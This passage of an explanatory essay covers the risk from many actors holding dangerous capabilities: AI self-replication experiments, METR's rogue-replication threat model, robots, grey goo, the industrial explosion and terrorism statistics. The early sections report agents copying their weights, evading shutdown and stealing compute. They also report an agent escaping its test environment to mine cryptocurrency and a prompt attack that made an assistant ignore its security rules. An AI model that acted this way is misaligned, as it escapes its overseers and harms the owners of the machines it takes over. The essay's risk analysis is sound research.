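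AISI, by contrast, reported no spontaneous attempts at self-replication in its tests, even though the models' measured ability to replicate rose from 5 to 60 per cent between 2023 and 2025. The lack of attempts is reassuring about typical behaviour but much less so about rare behaviour, because 3,000 tests without an attempt would be compatible with a true rate of one in 1,000. At that rate, a million instances in similar situations would make about 1,000 attempts.

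### Rogue replication

The evaluation group METR described a threat model called *rogue replication* in a 2024 post that Longterm Wiki reproduces. METR calls an AI agent *rogue* if no human or human organization controls it. In the model, rogue agents acquire resources, copy themselves and evade shutdown. METR concluded that there did not seem to be "decisive barriers" to rogue agents multiplying on a large scale.

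The two main challenges for an agent in this model are getting resources and avoiding shutdown. It could steal computing power, as Guan and colleagues' worm did, or earn money and rent it. Air and colleagues put the rent for a chip that can run Qwen3.6-27B at $1 to $2 an hour, or about $9,000 to $18,000 a year. A population of agents that rent chips would grow only if each earned more than its rent on average. Their ratio of earnings to rent is therefore a kind of reproduction number too, since an agent that earned twice its rent could support one additional copy.

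A self-copying AI would be easier to shut down if it rented computers openly, because the hosting company could close its accounts. Copies on stolen machines have no central point of control, but the machines' owners may notice and remove them. An agent running on a hosted model must first obtain its own weights, whereas anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model. In some of Palisade's runs, agents worked this out for themselves and downloaded the weights from a public website instead of copying them from the first machine.

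None of the experiments tested these obstacles together by requiring an agent to find its own targets on the open internet, cover its own expenses and survive active defenders for months. METR's conclusion is therefore a judgement about what seems possible, though experiments since 2024 have made parts of it more credible. They provide stronger evidence that deliberate release is dangerous, because a person can give the instruction, supply the first machine and choose the model. A worm released this way could later become rogue if its owner lost control of it.

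### Outside the laboratory

Some incidents outside replication experiments resemble parts of this process. Krebs on Security (2026) describes an attack on Cline, an AI coding assistant, that began with text designed to trick an AI system into ignoring its security rules. The attack installed an unauthorized copy of OpenClaw, a program for running AI agents, on thousands of computers and gave it full system access. The agents spread rapidly, but they did not copy themselves.

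According to Live Science, researchers linked to Alibaba reported in a December 2025 study that an experimental agent had broken out of its test environment and mined cryptocurrency without permission. Mining could in principle pay for computing power, so this is relevant to METR's first obstacle. But using a computer without permission is far from earning enough to support a growing population of copies.

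Agents like OpenClaw may also be able to spread without copying any weights. *personality self replicators*, an essay on the AI Alignment Forum, points out that small text files totaling about 50 kilobytes define such an agent. That is less than a two-millionth the size of the larger Qwen model, so the transfer would be very hard to notice. The new copy could use whatever model was available at its destination.

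This is not self-replication by the strict definition, because the agent does not copy its model. That helps defenders, since a company that hosts the model can cut off any accounts it recognizes as the agent's. Defenders lose this advantage if the agent can run an open-weight model on a captured machine. Copies that run on different models would also behave differently, and a copy using a weaker model might be unable to make further copies.

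### Replication in company safety frameworks

The largest AI companies have policies that base a model's required safeguards on its dangerous capabilities. Air and colleagues traced how replication was handled in two of these policies up to May 2026. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy at first required stricter protections, called ASL-3 safeguards, for models capable of autonomous replication. The 2024 version made replication a "checkpoint" that did not by itself require those safeguards, and version 3.0, from 2026, removed it from the ASL-3 thresholds. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework moved replication from its tracked capabilities to a research category, where it no longer affects whether a model can be released.

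Live in the Future criticized the timing because Palisade showed Anthropic's own model succeeding four times out of five only three months after Anthropic's change. This overstates the result, because Claude Opus 4.6 copied Qwen rather than itself. It is still reasonable to ask whether other tests in the frameworks can replace a replication test.

An AI that steals the machines it copies itself to has to break into them, so tests of hacking ability measure part of what it needs. Palisade's results suggest that these tests can't fully substitute for tests of replication. Claude Opus 4.5 gained full control of the target in all 37 runs in which it did not refuse, but produced a working copy in only 6. Opus 4.6 gained control in 35 of 36 runs and produced a working copy in 29. A test that ended at the break-in would have given the two models similar scores, even though Opus 4.6 produced working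 copies about five times as often.

A stricter threshold at Anthropic or OpenAI would apply only to their own models. The models that copied their own weights from machine to machine in Palisade's experiments were versions of Qwen, which anyone can download.

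## Cheap robots and machines that build machines

Software that copies itself needs computers that people have already built. Joy was more afraid of machines that multiply in the physical world, and discussions of that fear often confuse three situations. In the first, large numbers of people own cheap robots made in ordinary factories. Such robots already exist, but the machines in the other two situations do not. In the second, robots do all the work in those factories, so an industry can grow without human workers. In the third, one compact machine copies itself from raw materials, as a bacterium does.

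### Prices and numbers

*How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) estimates how many robots the world made in 2025 and how quickly yearly output had been doubling since 2022.

| Type of robot | Made in 2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | 8 years |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years |
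| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3.5 years |

The growth rate for humanoids is the least reliable, because it is measured from a tiny base and most buyers want them for research or marketing.

A basic four-legged robot from a Chinese manufacturer costs about $1,600. The G1, a child-sized humanoid from the Chinese company Unitree, costs about $13,500, according to Binder's *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026). Small drones are far cheaper, as the title of OODA Loop's *AI wrote the code to make a $100 drone stalk a person* indicates. War has increased demand for drones. Ukraine alone is on pace to make as many as six million in 2026, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *AI helped me (almost) build a killer drone* (2026).

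A cheap robot may still cost more than a human worker for the same task. Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026) estimates that robots can perform three-quarters of the physical tasks in American jobs, though mostly in limited settings, but can compete with human workers on cost for only 0.3 per cent of job tasks. If robot prices keep falling as they have in the past, the cost-competitive share will take 40 years to reach 10 per cent. This is good evidence against a sudden, large increase in working robots, but weaker evidence about misuse, because an attacker's robot need not be cheaper than a paid worker or last for years.

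### Robots in untrained hands

The owner of a cheap robot has little power to do harm with it if they can't make it do anything difficult. In August 2025, Anthropic tested how much AI helps people program robots. It randomly divided eight of its staff, none of them robotics experts, into two teams, only one of which could use Claude, and asked each team to program a four-legged robot to fetch a beach ball.

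Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025) reports that a team using Claude completed seven of eight tasks and a team without it completed six. The team with Claude took about half as long on the tasks both completed. Claude helped most with connecting to the robot and its sensors. The other team believed wrong information it found online, gave up on the easiest way to connect and eventually needed a hint. Neither team got its robot to fetch a ball by itself. The experiment had only two teams, and its participants used Claude every day at work, so it can't show how much an ordinary buyer would gain.

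The team with Claude also nearly caused a collision that day. It told its robot to walk forward at one metre per second for five seconds, forgetting that the other team's table was less than five metres away. An organizer caught the robot before it hit anything. Members of both teams suspected that the team without Claude had learned more about the robot's software. AI help may therefore let people operate machines they do not understand well, which makes accidents more likely.

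Less than a year later, *Project Fetch: Phase two* (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, 2026) gave most of the same tasks to Claude Opus 4.7 alone. A researcher connected the laptop, typed the first prompt and approved the model's commands. On the four tasks that both human teams had completed, the model took 9 minutes 35 seconds on average, compared with 181 minutes for the team with Claude and 361 minutes for the team without it. But Opus 4.7 could not fetch the ball either. It moved the robot behind the ball but could not control the robot well enough to knock the ball back to the start.

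*Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026) helps to explain why setting up a robot was so much easier than using it precisely. Moving a legged robot's joints directly requires about 83 commands a second, and the language models in the study could give fewer than one. When models controlled a simulated robot arm directly, the best completed 5.5 per cent of the kitchen tasks. Models did much better when they only specified where to go and a separate, trained program handled the movements. Such programs are widely available for four-legged robots.

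The newest results show the same gap between moving around and handling objects. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) tested language models controlling a simulated G1 in ten household and industrial tasks. The best, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts. Every model walked the robot to its goal every time, but none finished with any laundry in the washing machine.

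*Project Pilot*, by Anthropic and Andon Labs, tested how well AI models could write software to make a drone find and follow a particular person in an office. It split the job into five tasks and compared the models' programs with ones that people had written with AI help. Claude Fable 5 matched the people's programs at least once on four tasks, but its average result matched them on only three. In a test with a real drone, its program followed the person better than the comparison program did, but flew the drone into a wall that it had mistaken for a doorway.

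Building a drone is harder than programming one. The Bulletin's reporter, Matt Smith, had no relevant training and spent months trying to make an autonomous drone with help from chatbots and hired experts. He easily talked the chatbots out of their refusals, but their advice often failed on physical problems such as a misplaced wire. The drone eventually flew its programmed route, then crashed because it could not sense its altitude. This is only one novice's experience, and Project Fetch suggests that people get further when they start with a finished robot.

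A robot can also endanger people when nobody intends harm. In *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots*, Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (2026) tested five Claude models in six everyday situations. The models nearly always behaved safely when they only read about a situation, but often misunderstood it when they controlled a simulated robot. Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 runs. The researchers designed the situations to provoke failures, so real-world failure rates should be much lower. Even so, if a developer uses only written tests to estimate p, the chance that one instance causes a disaster, the estimate may be far too low for robots.

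### What many machines could do

Large numbers of machines can overwhelm a defence that would stop a few. If a defence has a 95 per cent chance of stopping each drone, independently of the others, an attack with ten drones has a 40 per cent chance of getting at least one through. With a thousand, about fifty get through, even if the defenders don't run out of ammunition. Many machines can also strike more places at once than police, ambulances and repair crews can reach.

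If every drone has a pilot, someone who wants to attack with a thousand must recruit hundreds of helpers, any of whom might refuse or inform the police. Autonomous drones would remove that obstacle. *Slaughterbots*, a 2017 film by the Future of Life Institute, depicts swarms that choose and kill their victims without human control. Nothing on that scale has happened. Elke Schwarz, who campaigns against such weapons, told the Bulletin that full autonomy is "not really that reliable" and that forces in Ukraine do not use it often.

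Premise 4, that one failure or a few would be catastrophic, also fits small drones poorly. If every drone killed one person, it would take 75 years of drone production at the 2025 rate to kill 15 per cent of the world's people, or about 1.2 billion, which is Bostrom's threshold. An attack could do much more damage per machine by destroying something that many people depend on, such as a power grid, but the outcome would then depend mainly on how quickly people could repair it.

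An attacker does not need to own the robots. Unitree makes about 40 per cent of the world's four-legged robots, which would be some 32,000 of those built in 2025. If they share a software flaw, one intruder might take control of many at once, even if each robot has a different owner and is harmless on its own.

### Von Neumann's constructor

All these robots come from factories that people run. In the 1940s, the mathematician John von Neumann worked out what a machine would need in order to make another like itself. His design has four parts:

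- The *constructor* builds any machine whose description it receives.
- The *copier* duplicates a description without acting on it.
- The *controller* operates the constructor and the copier in the right order.
- The *description* contains instructions for building the constructor, the copier and the controller.

The controller first passes the description to the constructor, which builds a new constructor, copier and controller. The controller then has the copier duplicate the description, puts the duplicate into the new machine and switches the machine on. The new machine has all four parts and can repeat the process.

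Without the copier, the constructor would have to build the description too, so the description would need to contain a description of itself, which would contain another, and so on without end. Living cells use the same method as von Neumann's machine, reading their DNA to make proteins and copying it when they divide. Von Neumann had the idea before anyone knew the structure of DNA.

Von Neumann first imagined a self-replicating machine that picks up parts from its surroundings. As *Are self replicating machines feasible* explains, theorists dropped this *kinematic* model in favour of cellular automata, which are patterns on a grid that change according to fixed rules. Some engineers have since returned to the kinematic model. The rules of a cellular automaton can create new parts, but a real machine has to obtain them.

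### Closure and the lunar factory

*Closure* is the share of a self-reproducing machine system's parts that the system can make itself. Engineers often measure it by mass. A system with 100 per cent closure needs only raw materials and energy.

In the summer of 1980, NASA brought a group together at the University of Santa Clara to study automation in space. Freitas and Gilbreath edited the results as *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (1982), which included a design for a factory on the Moon. Freitas (1981) describes how the factory would grow from a "seed" of 100 tons. Machines would mine lunar soil, refine it, make parts and assemble them. *Replicating systems concepts* (1982), the chapter on the factory, proposes that it build copies of itself that could also replicate.

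The designers aimed for the factory to copy itself once a year and thought it might make 90 to 96 per cent of its own mass. The rest would come from Earth as what they called "vitamin parts", light items that are hard to make, such as electronics, bearings and precision instruments. They wanted a lunar factory to start work early in the twenty-first century, but nobody has built one. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) describes a further study of the idea by Gregory Chirikjian and colleagues in 2002.

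Even a factory with high closure has to import a lot of parts. If c is the closure by mass, building M tonnes of machines requires importing (1 − c) × M tonnes of parts. At 95 per cent closure, a factory that starts at 100 tonnes and doubles every year would pass a million tonnes in its fourteenth year, and by then it would have imported about 50,000 tonnes of parts.

Whoever controls the imported parts can limit the factory's growth. If suppliers sent only 1,000 tonnes a year, the factory could add no more than 20,000 tonnes of machines a year, however large it had become, so its growth would change from exponential to linear. At 99 per cent closure, the same supply would allow 100,000 tonnes of new machines a year, and at 100 per cent there would be no imports to restrict.

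The last few per cent are the hardest. Space Settlement Progress' *Autonomous conversion of asteroids into rotating space settlements* calls complete closure "very challenging" and describes a plan that leaves solar cells and microelectronics for human colonists to add later. Measuring closure by mass can hide this problem, because a computer chip weighs almost nothing but requires some of the most complicated factories in the world. If chips made up a thousandth of the machines' mass, a million tonnes of machines would need only 1,000 tonnes of chips. Smugglers could move those much more easily than 50,000 tonnes of assorted parts, but very few companies could make them.

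Controlling imports would also be harder on Earth than on the Moon. A lunar factory can get electronics only by rocket, whereas a machine on Earth might buy them under a false name or strip them from cars and washing machines. Scavenged parts could keep a small population of machines going, but the parts vary so much that a machine would need considerable skill to use them.

### What working replicators were given

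Several teams have built systems they describe as self-replicating, but in each case people supplied the most difficult parts. The RepRap project, which Adrian Bowyer began at the University of Bath, developed a cheap 3D printer that prints many of the parts for another. By 2008, one of these printers had made about half the parts for a working copy, not counting nuts and bolts. People bought the motors, electronics and metal rods and assembled the copy.

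In 2005, Victor Zykov and colleagues at Cornell University demonstrated a robot that assembled a copy of itself from ready-made parts. The robot was a stack of four motorized cubes, each able to swivel and grip its neighbours with magnets. It bent over, picked up more cubes and stacked them into a second robot in about two and a half minutes. The researchers had built the cubes and kept placing new ones where the robot could reach them.

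In 2021, Sam Kriegman and colleagues put small clusters of frog cells into a dish with thousands of loose frog cells. As the clusters swam, they pushed the loose cells into piles, and some piles grew into new swimming clusters. An AI search for better shapes found one resembling Pac-Man, which extended the process to at most four generations. The process stopped unless the researchers supplied more loose cells.

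In 2025 work on "robot metabolism", Philippe Wyder and colleagues at Columbia University built magnetic bars that can lengthen and shorten. The bars joined into larger shapes, and a pyramid-shaped robot picked up an extra bar that helped it move downhill about two-thirds faster. Robots that can grow or repair themselves with parts from other robots would be useful, but could also make scavenging easier. However, every bar came with its own motors, battery and electronics, so the robots did not have to make any of these.

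### Grey goo

A replicator that could make everything it needs from common raw materials would not depend on imports that someone could cut off. K. Eric Drexler described the most extreme version in *Engines of Creation* (1986), which popularized the idea of molecular assemblers. Drexler imagined an assembler that takes 1,000 seconds to copy itself. After ten hours, or 36 doublings, there would be about 69 billion of them. In less than two days they would outweigh the Earth, if they did not run out of material. Drexler worried that tough replicators able to feed on living things could spread like pollen and destroy the biosphere within days. This is the "grey goo" scenario that alarmed Joy.

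In *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy* (2000), Robert Freitas, an editor of the NASA study, examined how fast this could happen. Replicators would need energy to break down living matter and rebuild it, and would release that energy as heat. Freitas assumed they would need about 100 megajoules per kilogram. If they worked slowly enough to warm the planet by only about 4°C, which he thought was near the limit for prompt detection, they would take around 20 months to consume the biosphere. Working faster would make them hotter and easier to detect. Their limited travel speed, a shortage of some chemical elements and the resistance of living things would slow them further.

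These limits lengthen the time replicators would need to consume the biosphere from days to months, but they do not show that grey goo is impossible. Freitas's reassurance depends on somebody watching for the heat and having a defence ready. The calculation also concerns the time to consume the whole biosphere, and replicators could devastate civilization long before then.

Chris Phoenix and Drexler himself made a more fundamental objection in *Safe Exponential Manufacturing* (2004), arguing that molecular manufacturing does not need free-living replicators. A factory could hold molecular machines in fixed positions and supply them with prepared chemicals and instructions. It could make parts for more factories, so that production grew exponentially, but it could not move around, live off natural resources or evolve. Production would stop if someone cut off the chemicals.

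An accident in such a factory would therefore not release grey goo. Someone would have to design a free-living replicator deliberately, and Phoenix and Drexler thought that this would be very difficult and that few people would have a reason to try. They still wanted governments to prohibit it, but were more worried about the weapons that the factories could make. Their argument is strong against Joy's fear of runaway accidents but weaker against the many-instance problem, because some people act without a sensible reason. For now, the difficulty of the task protects us more than the lack of motive does, since nobody has built even the simpler factory.

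### Robots that build robots

An industry can reproduce itself without molecular machines. *The industrial explosion* (Hadshar and Davidson, 2025), from the research organization Forethought, describes three stages in which AI could speed up physical production. AI first directs human workers, which Hadshar and Davidson think could raise physical output tenfold within a few years. Robots then replace the workers, and the factories and everything they depend on could double about once a year. Eventually, very small machines might double within days or weeks.

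The estimate for very small machines is based partly on how fast living things reproduce. One reader objected that evolution does not produce the fastest possible design, so machines might reproduce faster than living things. They might also do worse, since nobody has built one that can sustain itself on raw materials. The estimate for robot factories is much better supported because most of the technology already exists.

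Binder calculates that rate in more detail. The US government publishes tables showing what each of 402 industries buys from the others, such as the electricity and ore used to make aluminium. Binder replaces human labour in these tables with robots and computer chips, which the economy can also produce. He then uses a method devised by von Neumann to find the fastest rate at which such an economy could grow if it reinvested its output. With 2017 production methods, it would double roughly every year, or in well under two years after allowing for construction delays. If half the output went to consumers, the doubling time would be 20 months.

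The economy in this calculation makes everything it needs, so its closure is practically 100 per cent. But this takes hundreds of industries, including mines, steelworks and chip factories, spread over many places. No terrorist could hide it, and its owners or a government could switch off its power. It is therefore a very different kind of replicator from a worm on the internet or Drexler's assemblers.

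The result depends on AI that can do human work. Binder points out that a $30,000 robot replacing a worker who costs $30 an hour would pay for itself in six weeks if it worked around the clock. Anthropic's figure of 0.3 per cent describes today's robots, which are too slow or limited for most such jobs. The two estimates are compatible, but much has to change before Binder's could apply. Moorhouse interviewed Binder in *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026). Someone who reposted the interview on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that Binder's analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but "say very little about its likelihood".

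Supply chains would slow robot production at first. A humanoid needs *reducers*, gears that turn a motor's fast, weak spin into the slow, strong movement of a joint. Denain and Rivière calculate that the world makes about three million of one important type of reducer a year. At six per robot, that is enough for 500,000 humanoids a year. A new robot factory takes six to nine months to build in China, if funding is unlimited, and two years or more in most Western countries.

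Denain and Rivière also looked at how production responded to sudden demand in the past. American output of fighter planes grew 1.25-fold a year before the Second World War and 2.8-fold a year during it. They conclude that if demand for robots surged at the end of 2027, factories could clearly make 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and 5 to 10 million if the supply of reducers grew quickly. Production of 100 to 200 million drones a year seems achievable. These figures leave out the effect of robots helping to build robots, which would matter more later.

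Binder's own model also starts slowly. Electricity generation takes about four years to double and another two to double again. He considers raw materials a minor obstacle because mining accounts for only about 1 per cent of output, so even a large rise in mining costs would not slow growth much. This argument addresses cost better than time, since companies often need years to find a deposit and open a mine. Cheap oil would run out, and an economy that chose not to replace it with coal and gas would double closer to every two years.

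Energy sets a harder limit if the growth continues. Humanity uses about 20 terawatts, and the Earth absorbs about 120,000 terawatts of sunlight. If energy use doubled every year, it would pass 20,000 terawatts in ten years. To supply that, solar panels that are 20 per cent efficient would have to catch 100,000 terawatts, or five-sixths of the sunlight the Earth absorbs. Nuclear power could supply the energy instead, but its waste heat would make the planet dangerously hot. Yearly doubling therefore could not last a decade on Earth unless machines came to use much less energy. Five doublings would still fit within these limits and would make physical output 32 times as large.

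Some jobs might also be hard to automate. Binder replies that if people still had to do one task in twenty, workers who moved from the other nineteen could support a twentyfold increase in production. But those workers would have to be able to learn the remaining jobs, and the jobs couldn't be concentrated in a few places without enough room or equipment for more people.

An industrial explosion would probably begin with a few governments and large companies, because only they could pay for it. Binder is therefore mainly concerned about power. A country with a two-year lead in an economy that doubles every year would have four times its rival's output, and its rulers would no longer need their citizens as workers or soldiers. The danger from many instances would come from what the factories sold. If drone production doubled every year from its 2025 level, it would exceed 500 million a year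 after five years, or about one new drone for every sixteen people.

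## Who would cause the harm: malice, error and good intentions

Even if factories sold one drone for every sixteen people, almost none of the buyers would ever try to kill anyone. Premise 3 is that, among so many actors, some will misuse a dangerous capability or lose control of it. Sotos's model represents this risk by P, the unmeasured probability that one capable actor ends civilization in a given year.

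P is easier to judge when split into the chances of malice, accident and misjudgement, which add up to roughly P when all three are small. Some people set out to destroy, as the cult Aum Shinrikyo did in 1995 when it released the nerve gas sarin on the Tokyo subway. Others cause harm by accident. In 2007 foot-and-mouth virus leaked from a laboratory site at Pirbright, in Surrey, and infected cattle nearby. People can also do great harm by deliberately doing something they sincerely think is good but that others in their position would have refused to do. In 1859 Thomas Austin, an Australian grazier, imported a few rabbits to hunt, and their descendants stripped large areas of farmland.

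### The apocalyptic residual

Bostrom thinks that any large population includes a few people who would destroy civilization whatever the consequences for themselves, because somebody in it will do almost anything. The first attack would also make the idea of destroying civilization familiar to everyone else. He calls these few people the "apocalyptic residual" and finds it plausible that they make up more than one in a million people, or over 8,000 worldwide.

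These people are dangerous only if they also have the means. If they are as common among experts as in the general population, the 89,000 people who Righetti thinks could engineer a virus would include 0.09 of them on average. If ten million people could do it, the average would be ten.

One in a million is a guess, but mass shootings provide a rough check on it. In recent years the United States, with about 340 million people, has typically had five to ten public shootings a year that each killed at least four people. Seven a year would mean about 350 attackers in 50 years, or one for every million Americans. That is one attack per 49 million person-years, which is between the two values of P that Sotos considers. At that rate, 180,000 capable people would carry out about one attack every 270 years, and ten million would carry out one every five years. The comparison probably overstates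 the danger, since the United States has far more of these shootings than most rich countries, and few of the killers wanted to kill everyone.

Bostrom expects that shrinking the residual, through better mental health care or less extremism, would reduce the risk only a little. He estimates that halving it would cut the risk from an "easy nukes" kind of technology by only 5 or 10 per cent. Halving it prevents devastation only if the number of attackers needed lies between half the residual and all of it. Bostrom thinks a new weapon might be about equally likely to let one person kill a million people, ten million, a hundred million, a billion or everyone. That range covers about four factors of ten, and halving the residual covers 0.3 of one factor, so the risk falls by about 8 per cent.

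This reasoning applies once a weapon is so widespread that many of the people who still want to kill have it. When few people are capable of an attack, the expected number of attackers is well below one, and halving that number nearly halves the risk. Reducing the number of people who want to kill is therefore more useful before a capability spreads than afterwards.

The residual is also less uniform than the name suggests. *Maniacs, Misanthropes, and Omnicidal Terrorists* separates four aims: killing a large part of humanity, destroying civilization, starting a worldwide war, and causing extinction. Many dangerous people have only one of these aims. Someone who wants to bring down industrial society may not want to kill everyone, and so would have reason to avoid a weapon that might.

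A pathogen that spreads from person to person appeals to even fewer attackers, because it could kill their own supporters. Rees and Pinker argue in a joint article, *Martin Rees and Steven Pinker* (Rees, 2021), that this risk will always inhibit governments and terrorist groups with specific aims. They are more afraid of a deranged loner with biological training who thinks there are too many people and doesn't care who dies.

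The Irregular Warfare Initiative's *Determining the True Extent of Terrorism's Existential Threat* lists other possible motives, including apocalyptic religion, despair about the environment and a wish to end all suffering. Critch and Tsimerman add the wish to clear the way for AI and the enjoyment of ultimate power. These lists make it plausible that someone would want to cause a catastrophe, but they aren't evidence of how many people would.

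### Why so few have succeeded

Markus Binder (2025), who works at the terrorism research consortium START, describes a database of 593 events between 1990 and 2024, about 17 a year, that involved non-state attackers and chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. According to START, terrorists have actually used such weapons over 200 times. Most of the attacks were chemical, and most caused few casualties.

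The biological attacks were small too. In 1984 followers of the guru Rajneesh contaminated salad bars in Oregon with salmonella, which made 751 people ill but killed nobody. The anthrax letters of 2001 killed five Americans. The FBI concluded that the sender was a scientist at the US Army's biodefence laboratory.

Aum Shinrikyo came closest to having both the motive and the means. It had money, trained scientists and a belief in a coming apocalypse. Its subway attack killed 13 people and injured thousands, but its attempts at biological weapons failed. It also looked for a device that could cause earthquakes. Al-Qaeda set up a laboratory in Afghanistan to make anthrax but lost the laboratory in the invasion of 2001. Bostrom notes that both groups sought nuclear as well as biological weapons and would probably have used them. Kallenborn and Ackerman (2023) conclude in *Existential Terrorism*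 that several violent groups have shown an interest in harming humanity as a whole, but that their ambition has "vastly outweighed their capability".

Pinker gives the three obvious explanations for this record. He argues that few people are eager for senseless destruction, that fewer still also have the knowledge, intelligence and discipline to engineer a pathogen, and that complex plots tend to fail through mishaps, incompetence, defectors and surveillance.

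Suppose one person in a million wants to start a pandemic, one in a thousand of those has the skill, and one in ten of the skilled avoids both making mistakes and getting caught. Out of eight billion people, 0.8 would succeed. If AI raised the share with the skill to one in ten, 80 would succeed.

AI could clearly change the second explanation, but its effect on the third is harder to predict. A plotter who consults an AI model needs fewer accomplices, so there is less risk that one of them will go to the police. If an AI company hosts the model, however, the plotter leaves a record on the company's servers. A model running on the plotter's own computer leaves no such record, although buying equipment and materials might still attract attention.

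AI seems least likely to change the first explanation, that few people want mass destruction. Critch and Tsimerman imagine people competing to commit the worst atrocities in simulated worlds until talk of killing everyone becomes normal, but this is a story, not a forecast. If the number of people who want mass destruction stays small, it will limit the number of deliberate attacks, though AI would help more of them succeed. Aum's failures suggest that the number of successful attacks is still well below that limit, because the cult had the will and the money but technical mistakes stopped it.

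### Judging the likelihood of misuse

Goldstein and Sastry (2024), in *The PPOu Framework*, propose a way to judge how likely people are to use a given AI system for a given harmful purpose. It has three stages:

1. **Plausibility:** whether the system can do the harmful task at all, even once.
2. **Performance:** how well, how reliably and how cheaply it does the task compared with other tools.
3. **Observed use:** whether people actually use it for that purpose.

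Testers usually study plausibility by trying to make a system misbehave before its release. A success shows that the system can misbehave, but a failure does not rule it out, because a better prompt or an extra tool might have worked. Goldstein and Sastry therefore suggest adding a safety margin by treating a system that nearly succeeds at a task as able to do it.

How well AI performs matters because criminals have alternatives to it. In 2023, students at MIT got chatbots to suggest four pathogens that could cause a pandemic, which drew policymakers' attention. But the exercise did not compare the chatbots with a search engine, so it showed only that such misuse was plausible. Another experiment compared AI with human writers by sending political letters written by each to 7,132 American state legislators, who answered the AI-written ones only slightly less often. Somebody who wanted to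 fake public opinion would therefore lose little by using AI and would save a great deal of work.

Observing how people use a technology is the best way to correct guesses about their motives. In the 1980s American officials feared that publishing encryption code would help the Soviet Union break into US networks, but the real trouble came from criminals who used encryption to hide what they were doing. Goldstein and Sastry recommend recording who uses a system, for what and how often.

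Most known cases of AI misuse are familiar crimes. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that a criminal had used its coding agent to steal data from at least 17 organizations and extort them. Three months later it reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used the agent to attack about 30 companies and government bodies, a few of them successfully. The AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the work. These attackers wanted money and secrets, which are useful to them only if society keeps functioning.

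A case from May 2025 is closer to the apocalyptic residual. A 25-year-old man who thought it wrong to bring people into existence set off a car bomb outside a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, killing himself and injuring four others. Federal investigators said he had used an AI chat program to research explosives. The case shows that someone with one of the motives on the Irregular Warfare Initiative's list will use AI if it is available, though people had built that kind of bomb for decades without it.

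Estimating P requires counting both the attempts and the people who could have made one. A company that hosts a model can count its users and search their conversations, but nobody can do either for an open-weight model. Researchers can still learn about its misuse from police files, journalists and criminal forums. These sources mainly cover people who were caught or who talked, so the evidence on P is poorest for open-weight models, which nobody can recall after release.

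### Accidents

Anyone with the means to cause a catastrophe could cause one by accident, without malice. Torres (2016), in *Who would destroy the world?*, imagines 500 people who each have a 1 per cent chance per decade of pressing a doomsday button by mistake. The chance that at least one of them presses it within a decade is 1 − 0.99^500, or about 99 per cent. Torres concludes that error could be a greater threat than terror.

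The 1 per cent figure is made up, but the conclusion holds even with a much lower one. Suppose a million people have a dangerous capability for a decade. On Bostrom's guess, about one of them would use it deliberately. If each of the others has a one-in-a-million chance of making a disastrous mistake in that time, we should also expect about one accident.

Two things weaken the comparison. First, a murderer chooses the time and place that will do the most damage, whereas accidents happen where people work, often behind several barriers. Second, only people doing something dangerous can cause this kind of accident. Millions of people may own a model that could help to engineer a virus, but only those who try to engineer one can let it escape.

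Dangerous organisms have escaped even from people who handle them professionally. At Pirbright, foot-and-mouth virus probably leaked from faulty drains and left the site on the wheels of vehicles. In 1979, staff at a Soviet weapons plant in Sverdlovsk failed to replace an air filter, and the anthrax that blew out killed at least 66 people. The influenza that spread around the world in 1977 was almost identical to strains from about 1950, so it had probably been kept in a freezer until a laboratory accident or a vaccine trial released it. All three organisms came from professional institutions with safety rules, and amateurs probably would not do better.

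Software has also spread beyond its makers' control. In 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a worm that was supposed to spread quietly. It checked whether a computer already had a copy, but Morris feared that administrators would fake the answer, so he had it install another copy one time in seven even when the answer was yes. This happened so often that copies piled up until the machines stopped working. The worm disabled an estimated 6,000 computers, perhaps a tenth of the internet at the time.

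Stuxnet, which most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, was meant for Iran's uranium centrifuges but reached about 100,000 computers around the world. It did little harm to most of them because its creators had designed it to attack only a particular arrangement of industrial equipment. Morris took no comparable precaution with his worm. Anyone experimenting with a self-copying AI agent could make the same mistake with a program that finds new ways into machines by itself.

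### The Rees–Pinker bet

Rees's bet with Pinker on "bioterror or bioerror" covered both malice and accident. By "bioerror" Rees meant something with the same effect as a terror attack but without evil intent. He would win if either kind of event began before 2021 and caused a million casualties within six months. Natural pandemics did not count. Pinker accepted the $400 bet in 2017, with the winnings going to charity.

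Rees argued that by 2020, thousands or even millions of people would be able to cause a biological catastrophe, and that regulators would control them no better than they control drug users. Pinker replied that the odds are against any extreme and specific kind of event that has never happened. He also thought that people treat pessimists as responsible and optimists as naive, which distorts predictions.

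Covid-19 would count in Rees's favour only if it had come from a laboratory. In January 2021 most experts favoured an animal origin, which would have made Pinker the winner, but the two men agreed to wait until the evidence was clearer. According to Matt Ridley's *Wuhan wager*, they agreed in 2022 that Rees would win if at least two of eleven named public health agencies had stated by the end of 2024 that a laboratory origin was more likely than not.

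The forecasting site Metaculus ran the question as *Before January 1, 2025, will at least two public health agencies claim* (2020). It resolved as "No", so Pinker won by the agreed test. But a few weeks earlier he had told Ridley that he put the probability of a laboratory leak at 0.6. In *Betting men* (Pinker, 2024), he accepted that winning the bet would not settle the scientific dispute.

It remains unsettled. Ridley thinks Rees deserved to win. In Nature's *COVID’s origins*, 23 members of a World Health Organization advisory group write that most of the peer-reviewed evidence supports an animal origin.

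The outcome is therefore better evidence of the caution of health agencies than of the danger of biology. Even a clear result would have been weak evidence about that danger. Suppose a pessimist had put the chance of such an event before the deadline at 50 per cent and an optimist had put it at 5 per cent. An observer who thought them equally likely to be right, and then learned that nothing had happened, should still give the pessimist a 34 per cent chance of being right. The bet is a slightly better test of Rees's reasons. No amateur is known to have caused a biological disaster by 2020, so either the millions of capable people did not yet exist or hardly any of them were dangerous.

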